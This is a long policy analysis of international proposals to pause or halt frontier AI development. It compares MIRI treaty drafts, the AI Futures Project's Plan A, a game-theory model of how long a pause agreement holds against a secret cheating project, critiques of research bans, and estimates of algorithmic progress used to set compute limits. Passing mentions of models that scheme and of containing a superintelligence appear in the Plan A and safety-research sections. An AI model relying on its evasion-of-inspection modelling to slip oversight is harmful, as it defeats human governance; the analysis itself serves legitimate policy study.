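Fithian and Holliday consider only the case where both countries want a pause and each insists on proof that the other is complying. But on 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

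Eichengreen and his co-authors think the history of nuclear weapons shows that an agreement is worth trying. The Washington Free Beacon piece draws the opposite conclusion, pointing out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. The comparison is imperfect for both arguments, because the hardwired pause would also require the countries furthest ahead to give up their own best training hardware. The Mint article acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that an incomplete census of existing chips could undermine the pause. It also warns that the companies whose models remained in use could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

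## The case for open, inspected research and a shorter pause

Supporters of a shorter pause would rather monitor AI research than ban it, and they expect restraint to last years rather than decades. The most detailed version of this position is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They think companies would otherwise build superintelligence in 2030, and their plan would delay it until 2040.

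### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as they plausibly would. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, then move almost all of them to data centres that both can audit. The project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. The monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns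 with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

The two governments would limit what AI systems can do and raise that limit together until 2035, whereas MIRI's drafts would lower a limit on training. Companies would therefore keep training more capable models for several years. During the pause that followed, millions or even billions of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

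### Why the plan would publish research

Under Plan A's policy of total research transparency, companies would have to make their AI research public, but not the weights of their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the idea in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Governments wouldn't have to decide in advance which subjects are too dangerous to study. Regulators, rival governments and outside scientists would see new methods as they appeared, and regulators could then stop companies from using the dangerous ones.

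Publication should also slow the research. A company that spends heavily on a better training method would have to give it to its competitors, so it would have less reason to look for one. AI Futures Project consider this an advantage because they want progress to come mostly from adding chips. If the agreement collapsed, governments could destroy chips, but they couldn't erase knowledge of an algorithm. Under the plan, the United States and China could each disable the other's new chips remotely. Alternatively, the United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them with less risk of a world war. AI Futures Project accept that some algorithmic progress would continue, and think solving alignment without any is probably impossible.

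### What openness gives away

The obvious drawback of open research is that a secret project would get the world's best methods without having to develop them, and only a shortage of chips would hold it back. Nobody could reverse this later. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, readers raised this problem and a related one, that a published technique might make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. The plan's limits on large training runs would do little to prevent that.

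Publication would also probably discourage research less than the authors hope. The first company to use a new method would still have a head start. Many researchers like to publish, so a company that had to let them might recruit more easily. According to a commenter from the show, Romeo, one of the plan's defenders, found the recruiting argument compelling when it was put to him on a podcast. He said that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulators.

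That approach depends heavily on the regulators. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use, while academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. By the time the American regulator raises this with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, a report suggests that the method may make models more likely to scheme, and the regulator takes another month to call the President. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold. Although the story is invented, it shows a real weakness in Plan A, which relies on officials to notice a problem and then persuade other governments to act. Under MIRI's whitelist, the company would have needed approval for the technique first.

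A different critic wanted to keep openness between governments but end it for the public. American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, while researchers would need security clearances and sharing what they knew would be a serious crime. The critic argued that a ban on sharing could slow the field drastically, since Google published the transformer and researchers freely shared most of the advances behind it. AI Futures Project replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. They were open to it if governments had the will and could reduce that harm. Another participant pointed out that if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Publishing the method wouldn't solve this problem, because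 everyone else would then know it too.

### Inspecting and redirecting research without a treaty

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, who rejects a pause, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate. Evaluators inside a company could learn about risky research before it produced a finished model, but they or someone they report to would need the authority to stop it.

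The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed that companies move resources away from the riskiest research once AI crosses a threshold. This would restrict less of a company's research than a general halt. Someone would still have to decide which research is riskiest, and that is also the hard part of a ban.

### Why years and not decades

Alexander would rather use the time while an agreement is still practical, and finish within a decade or two. His first reason is that agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 after holding for decades. His second is that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips might use them to build a dangerous AI, although the project estimates this would take more than ten years. He also thinks keeping smaller and smaller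 computers from training dangerous models could eventually require measures that seem authoritarian, or slower economic growth in general.

The argument depends on whether AI systems can do most of the alignment research in that time. If MIRI's researchers are right to doubt it, Plan A would restart development with the main problem unsolved. The AI Futures Project concedes that Plan S, its sketch of a delay of more than 25 years, is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

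*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, gives some support for a short pause. In his model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if two countries race and 27% if both pause for a year while continuing safety research. It falls to 7% with a two-year pause and 2.3% with a three-year pause, but a fourth year only reduces it to 1.5%. These results assume that safety knowledge accumulates steadily and that the danger ends when the first country safely finishes developing its AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%.

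### How long an agreement could hold

Gan's model mainly estimates how long two rival countries would choose to keep an agreement to pause. One country is six months ahead of the other. During the pause, both stop research that makes AI more capable. Compute keeps doubling every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so a country's capacity for research doubles only once a year.

If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

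follower's progress per month = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. There is less left to learn as the gap closes, so it needs twelve months to make up a six-month lag. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the time would be:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. As compute grows, a increases, so a government that starts cheating later in the pause needs less time to catch up.

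The leader has to discover the project and restart its own development before the follower catches up. Gan describes detection as a matter of chance:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The window, w, is the number of months inspectors have to find a secret project, and m is the rate at which they would find one. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches about 32%. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At the cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring to find a secret project in 18 months on average. The chance of detection then reaches 32% after 6.9 months, so the agreement needs a window at least that long.

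| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Would both countries still cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than they think the agreement is worth.

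Changing the assumptions moves this date a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
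| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The result for cheaper monitoring depends partly on Gan's assumption of a three-year pause. After month 31.8, a cheat could not catch up before the pause ended, so the model no longer applies. His equations imply that in a longer pause, cooperation would end after about three years even if monitoring cost half as much.

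Gan calls the calibration behind these dates illustrative, so they aren't forecasts. He writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. Several of his other inputs, including the follower's lag and catch-up time, are judgments from the AI Futures Project. In the game, governments also consider a race less dangerous than his own simulation suggests. If they accepted the simulated 80% risk, the leader would at first prefer waiting to restarting the race, so its threat to respond wouldn't deter anyone. Cooperation would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The 32% chance of detection is also a weak safeguard, since a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three.

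The model doesn't directly test Plan A's research policy, but its results suggest that openness would have two opposing effects. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up, so publishing everything would probably shorten the window. But if open research made a secret project easier to recognise, it would reduce the cost of monitoring, and the agreement could last longer.

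### What the model implies for a halt of decades

If compute kept growing at Gan's assumed rate, an agreement could not last for decades in his model. Extending his equations gives a catch-up time of about a month after five years and about a day after ten. Each country would by then have a million times as much compute as at the start, which is unrealistic. But a halt that let companies keep building data centres would become less stable every year, even if everyone obeyed it.

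A cap on chip production would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. If total compute stopped growing on the first day, the equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, so the agreement could last as long as governments valued it equally. A cap imposed after two years would hold the catch-up time at about 6.6 months, slightly too short for the agreement to last at Gan's monitoring cost. Removing chips, as the hardwired pause would, could lengthen it again.

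Better algorithms could undo much of this benefit. In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, and a secret project could use the new methods, its catch-up time would shrink almost as quickly as if nobody had capped the chips. Gan's model excludes this effect because it assumes that both countries stop capability research.

Gan's cheat can draw on more compute as its country's total grows, but under Plan A nearly all new chips would be in audited data centres. A government that wanted to stay hidden could use only the chips that inspectors had missed. AI Futures Project worry that capping chips would make this hidden stock more important. They argue that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of legal data centres, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.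 The person who had proposed dismantling it replied that spies would probably find such a project and that its chips would mostly wear out after about five years.

A reader of *AI 2040* thought Plan S was wrong to let chip factories expand, even slowly, during its much longer halt. If the agreement eventually failed, companies would resume with far more compute than they had when the halt began, and progress could be much faster than if there had never been a halt. The reader would reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones, extending the restrictions on research from AI to hardware.

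## The case against restricting research at all

The AI Futures Project would publish AI research but let regulators stop companies from using dangerous methods. Others want no special limits on research. They argue that someone else would rediscover any forbidden idea, that officials would misuse the power to ban ideas, that safety research would suffer, and that progress would return suddenly when the ban ended.

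### Who opposes the restrictions

Most of these critics were responding to one of three proposals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for a worldwide ban that includes research into better algorithms. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a statement asking governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

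The bill's pause would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. Both mainly restrict AI systems, so criticism of the bill isn't necessarily criticism of a ban on publishing algorithms.

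Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects any halt. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises his view that governments should monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead of "outlawing the advancement of knowledge itself". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks the research ban directly. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a ban on superintelligence research futile and potentially dangerous.

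Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also opposes a prohibition. He gave his reasons in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate with Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball expects AI regulation to develop gradually, mostly in response to lawsuits and practical experience.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would accept a halt, but only a short one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responds to plans such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, including their ban on algorithm research. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. His simplest calculation gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds in curing disease and ageing. If x is the chance that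 it immediately kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that the alternative is never to build superintelligence. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety improves over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually one of less than ten years.

The hardwired pause and Plan A would also halt development without banning research. People who want a halt can argue against the research ban itself, but they can't use Castro's objection that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, because it is also an objection to the halt they support.

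### Other people would rediscover the ideas

Researchers can independently discover the same algorithm. If governments banned algorithmic research, universities and large companies would stop, while secret state projects and people who ignore the law could continue. The ban would delay the most responsible developers and give the others a chance to catch up. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a similar argument, that a ban would be unenforceable and would push research underground or towards less trustworthy governments.

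The argument depends on the remaining researchers making progress fast enough to matter. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law could stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private and that some might form underground networks. But *Why a research ban?*, a page on that site, claims that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If both figures are right, between a handful and a few dozen people would carry on. The 99.9% is a guess, though, and it wouldn't apply to scientists whose own government had ordered them to continue.

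A ban could also be useful without preventing every rediscovery. Suppose a secret project has a hundredth of the chips it needs to train a dangerous model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that margin lasts 4.2 years. If a ban made progress five times slower, the margin would last 21 years. Secret projects would also lose the published research they now learn from.

Castro also objects, in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), that China won't stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. This is a good argument against a ban by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that China has also signed. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. A government that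 doubted the danger, or thought it could control the result, might disagree. So the rediscovery argument is most convincing when a capable government is determined to cheat, and much less so when the people breaking the ban are isolated and have few chips.

### Officials would misuse their power

To ban superintelligence, legislators have to define it, and Ball thinks their definition would cover many useful technologies. He imagines an AI that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning, but doesn't threaten anyone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, gives some support to this worry, since it includes any system that people could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced appears to be narrower. The Standard describes its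 general definition as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields.

Tegmark replies that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could instead require companies to convince independent experts that their systems are safe, much as drug companies do. Ball doubts that this would work for systems that can do almost anything, because the regulator would need authority over a huge range of activities. He also expects the many established businesses and professions threatened by AI to use the regulator as a "cudgel" against technological change. They could, for example, press it to reject any model that causes job losses. He thinks that allowing only an approved group to continue the research might create a "global governmental cartel".

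Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that a cabinet-level regulator could become politicised. Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls their plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says enforcing it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The review exaggerates when it says all AI research would have to stop, since MIRI's treaty drafts leave some of it legal. But a ban could easily outlast its purpose, since either the United States or China could keep the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in force.

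These criticisms assume that a research ban would give governments much more power than they have now, or more than AI companies would gain without one. MIRI's researchers dispute both assumptions. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that the treaty would also forbid governments themselves to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that enforcement would be less invasive if governments acted now, while advanced AI still requires a huge number of specialised chips.

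Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the agreement's central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But they think continuing without an agreement carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. In their view, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it managed to control the system, perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and there might be no way to take it from them.

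This is a strong reply to anyone who expects companies to build superintelligence soon. It is less likely to persuade Castro, who considers many of the worst risks speculative. It also does little to justify banning research in particular. A halt that restricted only chips and training would prevent the same concentration of power for as long as it held, without letting officials decide which ideas are forbidden. So MIRI's researchers still have to show that a halt would fail without research restrictions.

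### Safety research would suffer

Ball thinks researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he also said he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. Castro wants safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

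Safety researchers and people trying to make AI more capable study many of the same things, such as how training changes a model's behaviour. Someone who works out why a model pursues the wrong goal might also learn how to make it better at pursuing a useful one. A research ban might lead a cautious scientist to avoid the subject, or prevent them from publishing the result for others to check.

How serious this would be depends on how much researchers can learn from the models that remain legal. MIRI's draft would leave today's models available, and their known faults would give safety researchers plenty to work on. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who signed the 2025 statement, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. He supports prohibiting superintelligence in the meantime, so he evidently doesn't think safety research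 requires building it first.

Ball's argument works only if researchers could keep a superintelligence contained while they tested it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that people could recover if containment failed. Neither side can settle this with current models, because the ease of containing one is little evidence that people could contain a model much more intelligent than they are.

Whether a temporary halt is worthwhile could depend on how research restrictions affect safety work. In Bostrom's model, long delays make most sense when safety improves fairly slowly but steadily. If safety barely improves, waiting gains little while people continue to die from other causes, so launching earlier is better in the model, unless the initial risk is extremely high, in which case never launching is best. A research ban that nearly stopped safety work could therefore remove the main reason for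 waiting, at least for people who think the current risk is moderate.

### Progress could return suddenly

During a long halt, companies might accumulate chips they couldn't use for large training runs, and researchers might accumulate ideas they weren't allowed to test. If the halt ended or collapsed, AI could then improve faster than governments could respond. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument about nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading. In slides for a World Bank conference, he claims that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". He would rather make society more resilient. His argument is about the spread of AI in general, and he doesn't explicitly apply it to research bans.

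The table shows how much the largest possible training run would grow over a five-year halt on training, measured by the compute it would need with the methods in use when the halt began. In each scenario, the world's stock of AI chips either stays constant or doubles every year, and research either stops or triples training efficiency every year.

| | Chips stay constant | Chips double each year |
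|---|---|---|
| Research stops | No growth | 32 times |
| Research continues | 243 times | 7,776 times |

Free research makes the possible jump on the day the halt ends larger than a research ban would. A ban would make things worse only if scientists made the delayed discoveries very quickly afterwards. If they made five years of progress in one, efficiency would rise 243-fold that year, and officials would have had little warning of the new methods. With free research, governments could see the methods coming and lower the compute limit, but people could also use them to cheat during the halt. Nobody knows how fast researchers would catch up, and some discoveries may have to wait for earlier ones.

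Governments could reduce the hardware part of the problem by stopping chip production or removing existing chips. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they want people to be able to keep using current AI. They acknowledge that a country could abandon the agreement and use its chips to build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

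Supporters of restriction can reply that if the halt ends as planned, governments needn't lift every limit at once. The monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest could introduce new methods gradually. That wouldn't help if the agreement collapsed first, and Scher and colleagues accept that secret state projects or countries outside the agreement could make it fail.

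## How fast the limit would have to fall

Most of the calculations so far are based on training becoming three times as efficient each year, or 243 times as efficient after a five-year halt. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the five-year gain would be nearly 7,800-fold, and at sixteenfold a year it would be about a million-fold. Published estimates span this whole range, so a government that wanted to lower a compute limit on a schedule would have to decide which to believe.

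### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need each model's release date, training compute and score on some test. Companies often keep the compute secret, and the best models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, so usable data is scarce.

The simplest method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One or two unusual models can change the result enormously. The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once, separating the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. This makes better use of the data but requires more assumptions, and the result can be badly wrong if models don't behave as the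 equation assumes.

How important better algorithms appear also depends on the score chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models could reach an easy score just by using more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. An early model might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard score, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

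### The historical baseline of about threefold

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their equation was roughly:

prediction error = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

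Effective parameters and effective data grow every year even if the actual amounts don't. If a new model with one billion parameters performs like an older one with two billion, its effective size is twice its actual size. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so multiplying the yearly growth factors for effective parameters and effective data gives the growth in effective compute.

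"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models", a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The study covers only pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and leaves out later steps such as training a model to reason. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and reports another researcher's argument that correcting it could make the estimated growth in efficiency as much as nine times slower.

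Several other measurements are close to threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models instead of the compute used to train them, and found that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain from better algorithms at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency.

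### Epoch's newer estimate of about sixfold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in compute but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

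e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold progress a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Including the statistical error for each family, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Using the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to ninefold.

### MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold for catching up

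Scher made a much higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. He drew trend lines for models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch's estimates of training compute and an index that averages ten tests. The median line showed a 16-fold fall each year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data showed a fall of almost 60-fold a year.

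The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Training did not become ten times as efficient in that week, so the line overstates the rate of progress.

A reader of the full post argued that a few wasteful models like Grok 3 caused the high result. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models the reader had named, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The reader accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests and because newer models spend longer reasoning. Both agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. Scher predicted that matching a September 2025 DeepSeek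 model a year later would take a twentieth of the compute, and the reader predicted about a thirteenth.

Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Basis | Improvements included | Reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
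| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 tests | Pre-training and some post-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Pre-training and some post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgment based on earlier studies | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference arises because the researchers were trying to measure different things. Scher wanted to know how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an existing capability. Epoch's main estimate is about progress at the frontier, where developers are trying to reach a capability for the first time.

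Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. His 2025 study left out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include what it took to train the larger model. Scher kept them in because future developers will also be able to use existing models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that efficiency improved much more for catching up than at the frontier. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

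How fast a compute limit should fall therefore depends on which models governments are worried about. If they want to stop people from reproducing today's best models, they should plan for catch-up progress. If the danger begins with a capability that nobody has reached, the slower frontier rate is more relevant, because there is no stronger model to distil. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use in the draft agreement is probably too low in either case, at least while research continues freely. Scher's own, much higher estimate came out a month after the draft.

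None of these studies can fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. The limit has to fall either way, but the distinction matters a lot for a research ban. Ho suspects that most of the progress may come from data, so a ban that covered only algorithms could miss most of it.

Progress may also be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the efficiency gained over the networks of the early 2010s came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. Ho calculates that the results imply progress of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. If the pattern holds, a limit would not need to fall as fast once it was lower. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation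 across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurements at several scales among the data researchers still need.

### The schedule at different rates

Suppose the best model at the start of a halt took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This is about what 100,000 H100s could do in five months at 40% of their peak speed, so it is a reasonable low estimate for GPT-6 Astra if Fithian is right about the number of chips. MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower. If training becomes r times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model within a fixed limit after:

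years = ln(500) / ln(r)

If training efficiency triples each year, a 500-fold gain takes about 5.7 years (ln 500 / ln 3 = 6.21 / 1.10). To match the model within the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer would need a 50,000-fold gain.

| Progress per year | Same capability at 10^24 FLOP | Same capability at 10^22 FLOP | 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 2.5 years |
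| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 6.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |

The last column shows how the limit on unmonitored clusters would change. To ensure that the largest unmonitored cluster still needed about two years for a run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP, the limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in ln(16) / ln(3), or 2.5 years. After that, officials would have to start monitoring individual chips slower than an H100.

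The first two columns show when a fixed limit would fail, assuming the model in question is dangerous. To keep the original 500-fold margin, governments would have to lower the limit from the beginning. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP if progress were threefold a year, and 4.6 × 10^18 if it were sixtyfold. A single H100 at half its peak speed could perform the second amount of computation in about two and a half hours. No government could enforce a limit that low, so if catch-up progress continued at sixtyfold a year, lowering the limit would stop working within a few years.

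Fast progress would also make yearly reviews too slow. Officials who changed the limit once a year would have to set it low enough to be safe on the last day of that year. At threefold yearly progress, the limit would start three times lower than necessary. At sixtyfold, it would start sixty times lower, which would outlaw a lot of harmless training. With monthly reviews, it would start only 1.1 times lower than necessary at threefold progress and about 1.4 times lower at sixtyfold.

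Officials would also need to notice if progress sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' 2025 method detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. A halt would make detection harder, because the method relies on a steady supply of new models to test.

### How much a research ban would slow the decline

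All these schedules assume that researchers carry on as before. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban.

How much this would slow progress depends on the returns to research effort. One possibility is that progress is proportional to effort, so a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. But a large field also duplicates a lot of work, and a smaller one might concentrate on its best ideas. If progress goes with the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort still produces 32% of the progress. Over T years, the total gain in efficiency is:

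gain = r^(T × s^p)

Here s is the share of effort that remains, and p is 1 if progress is proportional to effort or ½ if it follows the square root. With threefold progress before the ban and 10% of the effort left, 20 years work out as follows:

- If progress is proportional, researchers make 20 × 0.1 = 2 years' worth of progress, and 3^2 = 9.
- If it follows the square root, they make 20 × 0.316 = 6.3 years' worth, and 3^6.3 is about 1,000.

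| Progress before the ban | Effort left | 20-year gain if proportional | 20-year gain with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 10% | 9-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 3-fold a year | 1% | 1.2-fold | 9-fold |
| 6-fold a year | 10% | 36-fold | 83,000-fold |
| 6-fold a year | 1% | 1.4-fold | 36-fold |

Without a ban, threefold annual progress would make training about 3.5 billion times as efficient in 20 years, so a ban that held the gain to 1,000-fold would still slow progress enormously. But whether the gain is ninefold or 1,000-fold matters for the limit. With a ninefold gain, nobody could match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model within a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP during those 20 years. With a 1,000-fold gain, someone could do it after about 18 years, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to one chip after eight years.

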